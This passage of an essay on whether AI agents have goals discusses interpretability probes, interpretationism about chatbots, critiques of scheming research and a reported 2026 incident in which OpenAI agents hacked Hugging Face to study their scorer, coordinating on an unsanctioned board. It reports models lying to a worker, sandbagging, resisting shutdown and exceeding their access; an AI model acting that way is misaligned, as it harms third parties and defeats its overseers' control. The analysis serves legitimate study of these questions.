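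Their other figures make this less convincing. On 15 × 15 grids, about 13 per cent of all moves were right only on the decoded map, and about the same share were right only on the true grid. On 7 × 7 grids, the figures were about 1 and 9 per cent. If the model acted on the decoded map, its moves should fit the map better than the grid. On small grids, at least, the probe has probably lost details that the model still uses. Arghal and colleagues reply that the model is uncertain about positions, and show that its moves fit better if one allows several candidate positions for the model and the goal. But this also makes the test easier to pass, because more moves count as right. A useful control would be to score the model's mistakes against maps with equally large errors that did not come from its own activity.

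### From a map to a goal

According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, philosophers who look for beliefs and desires inside language models usually require a state that carries information, has content that can be true or false, can cause things, and plays a certain role in the system. The decoded map carries information and can be wrong. To test whether it causes anything, Arghal and colleagues copied activity from a run where the goal or the model's position was different, and checked whether the model then chose the move that suited that run. Copying activity in a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying it in all layers at once did, but that is not very different from showing the model the other grid.

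The model may still use its map despite these failures, because the map may be spread over many layers. Chalmers describes a clearer success with a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. When researchers changed the network's internal activity to represent a white piece on one square instead of a black one, its moves suited the altered board.

Even if Arghal and colleagues had achieved the same with their grids, they would have found something like a belief, not a goal. A model instructed to stay away from the goal square would also need to represent the square's location, and the same probe could presumably find that representation. The difference between the two models would have to lie in a state that directs one of them towards the square.

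The model's plans are closer to being such a state. A decoder predicted the next move correctly in 66.5 per cent of cases from activity after the reasoning, compared with 41.5 per cent from activity before it. It predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3 per cent of cases from activity before the reasoning, where guessing would succeed in about 0.1 per cent. A plan is plausibly directive, but its content is a series of moves, which the model should abandon if a wall appears, while keeping the same goal.

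One could look for the goal itself in the following way:

1. Put a star and a circle on many grids. On some runs tell the model to reach the star, and on others the circle.
2. Find activity that differs between these runs even when the grid is the same.
3. Copy the "star" activity into runs where the model has instructions to reach the circle.

If this activity directs the model to the star, the model should now go towards the star whether it is on the left or the right of the grid, and find its way round walls. The probe should still decode the same map. Activity that only meant "go left" would fail when the star is on the right.

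An analogue of outcome devaluation needs more care. A model that follows instructions will stop going to the star if the experimenter announces that it is worthless, which tells us little. The rats had to combine two things they had learned separately. To test a model for the same ability, one could train it to collect stars and circles for points, teach it away from the grid that collecting stars now loses points, and then return it to the grid without showing it any scores. If it avoided the stars from the first run, it would have combined what it had learned about reaching them with their new value. Disabling the "star" activity should then remove this sensitivity but leave the model able to navigate, just as damage to the prelimbic cortex left rats able to press levers.

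Such an experiment would provide the evidence of use that Chalmers asks for, but the researcher would have to observe the model's behaviour to get it. Looking inside an agent narrows down what its behaviour might mean, but does not replace observing that behaviour.

### What a chatbot wants

It is harder to say what a chatbot such as ChatGPT is trying to do, because it can talk about anything and take on almost any personality. *What does ChatGPT want?: An interpretationist guide* (Goldstein and Lederman, 2025) addresses this question. According to interpretationism, the family of views to which Dennett's belongs, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if they explain its behaviour well (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*).

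An interpretationist could start with what ChatGPT usually does. It answers questions, tries again when a user points out a mistake, and refuses some requests however the user words them. The hypothesis that it wants to be helpful but does not want to assist with crimes predicts much of this behaviour. An interpretationist can use this hypothesis without assuming anything about how the chatbot works inside or whether it feels anything.

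In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) raises the case of ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned people's remarks into questions. On an interpretationist view, ELIZA might seem to want to know more about the person typing. An interpretationist can answer that a few simple rules explain everything ELIZA does, so the supposed desire adds nothing. Jonathan Bennett separated animals from thermostats in the same way. But this answer makes the difference between ELIZA and ChatGPT a matter of degree, and Congdon thinks it is not.

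Goldstein has also defended a test that depends on a system's internal states. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations and dispositions to act. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a chatbot's words could have literal meanings only if it had certain intentions, which it cannot plausibly have. Lederman and Mahowald consider an inference in the other direction, from meaning to intention. Language models can coin new names for things, and one explanation of how those names refer to anything is that the models have beliefs and intentions. Both arguments rely on a view about whether a chatbot's words mean anything, so neither will persuade someone who rejects that view.

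Role-play is the more practical problem. A chatbot asked to play a pirate will say that it wants treasure, but one could reasonably object that only the character wants it. An actor playing a pirate also talks about treasure, but he has desires of his own, which explain why he leaves the stage when the fire alarm rings. We could look for something similar in the chatbot. A pirate should have no scruples about explaining how to make a bomb, so if the chatbot refuses while still talking like a pirate, something other than the character's desires is affecting its behaviour.

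A commenter on the blog pauldfr, apparently Goldstein, argues that talk of role-play comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs and desires that belongs to the whole model. The commenter would instead assign beliefs and desires to individual agents, roughly one for each conversation. Chalmers reaches a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He says that we talk to "quasi-agents" tied to particular conversations, with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". The prefix leaves open whether these are real agents, beliefs and desires.

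This suits interpretationism well, because one conversation is usually more coherent than a million conversations with different people. But a company that wants to know whether its model is safe also needs to know what the agent in the next conversation will want, and that depends on the model that produces all these agents. What the character can do also matters, because a chatbot with access to a bank account could actually take money while playing a thief.

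### Loose talk of scheming

Researchers who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour often describe their findings in terms of intentions. They use *scheming* to mean the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe impressed her trainers by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but nobody had counted how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense. Herbert Terrace recorded everything that another chimpanzee, Nim, signed and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

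Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in research on scheming. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a human worker online and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA. They point out that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model. In another study, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it gave more wrong answers than a model told to answer correctly. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that models may hide their abilities, but the result does not rule out the simpler explanation that models follow instructions.

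They also object to the menacing stories in which researchers place their models. Suppose researchers tell a model to solve as many problems as possible "at all costs", then tell it to shut down, and it sometimes carries on working. A model might waver in the same way if it were told to recommend one dessert and then learned that another was better, but the shutdown story makes the wavering sound like an attempt to survive.

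A good control would be to run both versions and compare them. If models resist shutdown much more often than they switch desserts, something besides the conflict between instructions must explain it. If the rates are equal, we have no reason to suppose that the model has survival as a goal. Equal rates would still matter for safety, since a model that keeps running because of confused instructions is as hard to stop as one that keeps running on purpose, though the remedy would be different.

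Summerfield and colleagues also criticise some of the words used to describe models. One study found that models could tell transcripts of tests from those of ordinary conversations, and concluded that models often "know" when someone is testing them. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program that sorts photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes does not know whether its own computer is indoors. They also doubt that a model can "pretend", because pretending requires having an identity separate from the assumed one. This objection would also rule out many ordinary attributions of desire to the model as a whole, but someone who attributes desires to the agent in each conversation could accept it and still say that the agent in one conversation is deceiving its user.

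### Assigning a motive after the fact

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand why, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they concluded that the agents' motive was to understand the workings of the scorer, the program that graded them in a test of hacking skill.

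This is a practical case of the multiple-goal problem. The agents could have broken in to steal the answers to the test, to harm the company or to find out about the scorer, and a list of what they did to Hugging Face's computers might fit all three goals. The investigators relied largely on what the agents had written in their reasoning and in more than 70,000 messages to one another on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. In a thread that The Code reposted, an investigator explains that they read the reasoning in aggregate, with help from other AI systems, to learn, for example, whether the agents knew that people would not want them to act this way.

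A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why it acts. In experiments that Summerfield and colleagues describe, researchers gave models a hint about the right answer. The models often changed their answers to match the hint, but mentioned it in their reasoning only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, which is another reason for care.

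The messages are better evidence than private reasoning because other agents read them. If one agent proposes finding out how the scorer works and others then do so, the proposal has helped bring about what it describes. Like the honeybee's dance, it is a directive representation that an observer can read without a probe. At least one agent refused to take part, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes its reasoning, which called another agent's conduct "malicious". So the situation did not force every agent to behave the same way, and in this agent, at least, behaviour matched reasoning.

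Summerfield and colleagues' objection to contrived stories applies less here, because the investigators were explaining something that had happened, not a scene written to provoke misbehaviour. Their demand for controls still applies. In a sealed copy of the test, investigators could give some agents a full description of the scorer and others only the answers. If the agents' goal is to understand the scorer, the first group should stop searching and the second should continue.

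The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to go further, with questions such as whether an agent would have done worse things in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced its behaviour. When looking for a purpose, Braithwaite would have asked the first question and Skinner the second. Outsiders rarely get the access needed to answer these questions, and one reader of the investigators' report criticised OpenAI for the restrictive terms it set for the investigators' access.

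### An agent that feels nothing

Suppose that an artificial agent passes every test so far. It reaches its targets round obstacles, corrects for disturbances, learns from its results, and stops working for an outcome as soon as it learns that the outcome has lost its value. Suppose also that it feels nothing. The positions disagree about whether it has goals:

| Position | Does the agent have goals? |
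|---|---|
| Tolman, Braithwaite, Nagel | Yes, because its behaviour has the right pattern |
| Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow | Yes, because it corrects errors in reaching a target |
| Skinner, Wright | Yes, if it acts as it does because of what such acts achieve |
| Dennett and other interpretationists | Yes, because ascribing goals to it predicts what it does |
| Woodfield, Okasha | Yes, if an inner state represents the goal and guides the behaviour |
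| Millikan, Papineau, Shea | Yes, if its inner states also have the right history |
| Bedau | Only if reaching the target does someone good, or someone believes that it does |
| Searle | Not in the sense that requires desires, unless its states could become conscious |
| Locke, Jonas | No |

Russell's definitions of purpose and desire would include the agent, but his later remark about nervous tissue would rule it out.

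For Millikan and Papineau, whether an artificial agent has goals depends largely on how it came about. Training can provide the right kind of history, because it strengthens inner states that lead to good results. But developers first train a language model to predict text. A state that survived because it helped to predict what people write about keys may have the function of predicting text, not getting keys. Later training on completed tasks could give it a new function, so a function theorist would need to know which training shaped the state.

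Dickinson's position is less clear than the tests might suggest. The agent meets his definition of goal-directed action. His theory of incentive learning gives feeling a role, but it is about rats, and he could treat the agent as a planner that learns values in some other way.

Jonas would class the agent with the torpedo, which only serves its owner's purposes. One could try to answer this objection by building an agent that must earn the money for its electricity, and so depends on its own success as an animal does. But Jonas also requires the need to be felt, so he would still deny that the agent has purposes of its own, and would then disagree with Millikan only about whether purpose requires feeling.

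Chalmers thinks part of this dispute is verbal. There are several notions of belief and desire, he argues, and researchers can use the less demanding ones without deciding whether AI systems have minds. In a less demanding sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. *Deflating Deflationism (2025)* similarly allows that ordinary practice gives us some reason to credit language models with less demanding kinds of belief and desire, though further evidence could overturn that reason. It urges more caution about consciousness.

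The choice of words matters more if desires affect how well off someone is. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that many theories of mental states, combined with leading theories of wellbeing, imply that some existing AI systems have wellbeing. For example, if a life goes well to the extent that its subject's desires are satisfied, and our agent has desires, then blocking its path makes it worse off even though it feels nothing. Anyone who finds this absurd can side with Locke and deny that the agent has desires. One can also accept that the agent has desires that explain what it does, but treat what we owe it as a separate question. On this view, frustrating its desires doesn't harm it, because harm requires a subject who can feel.
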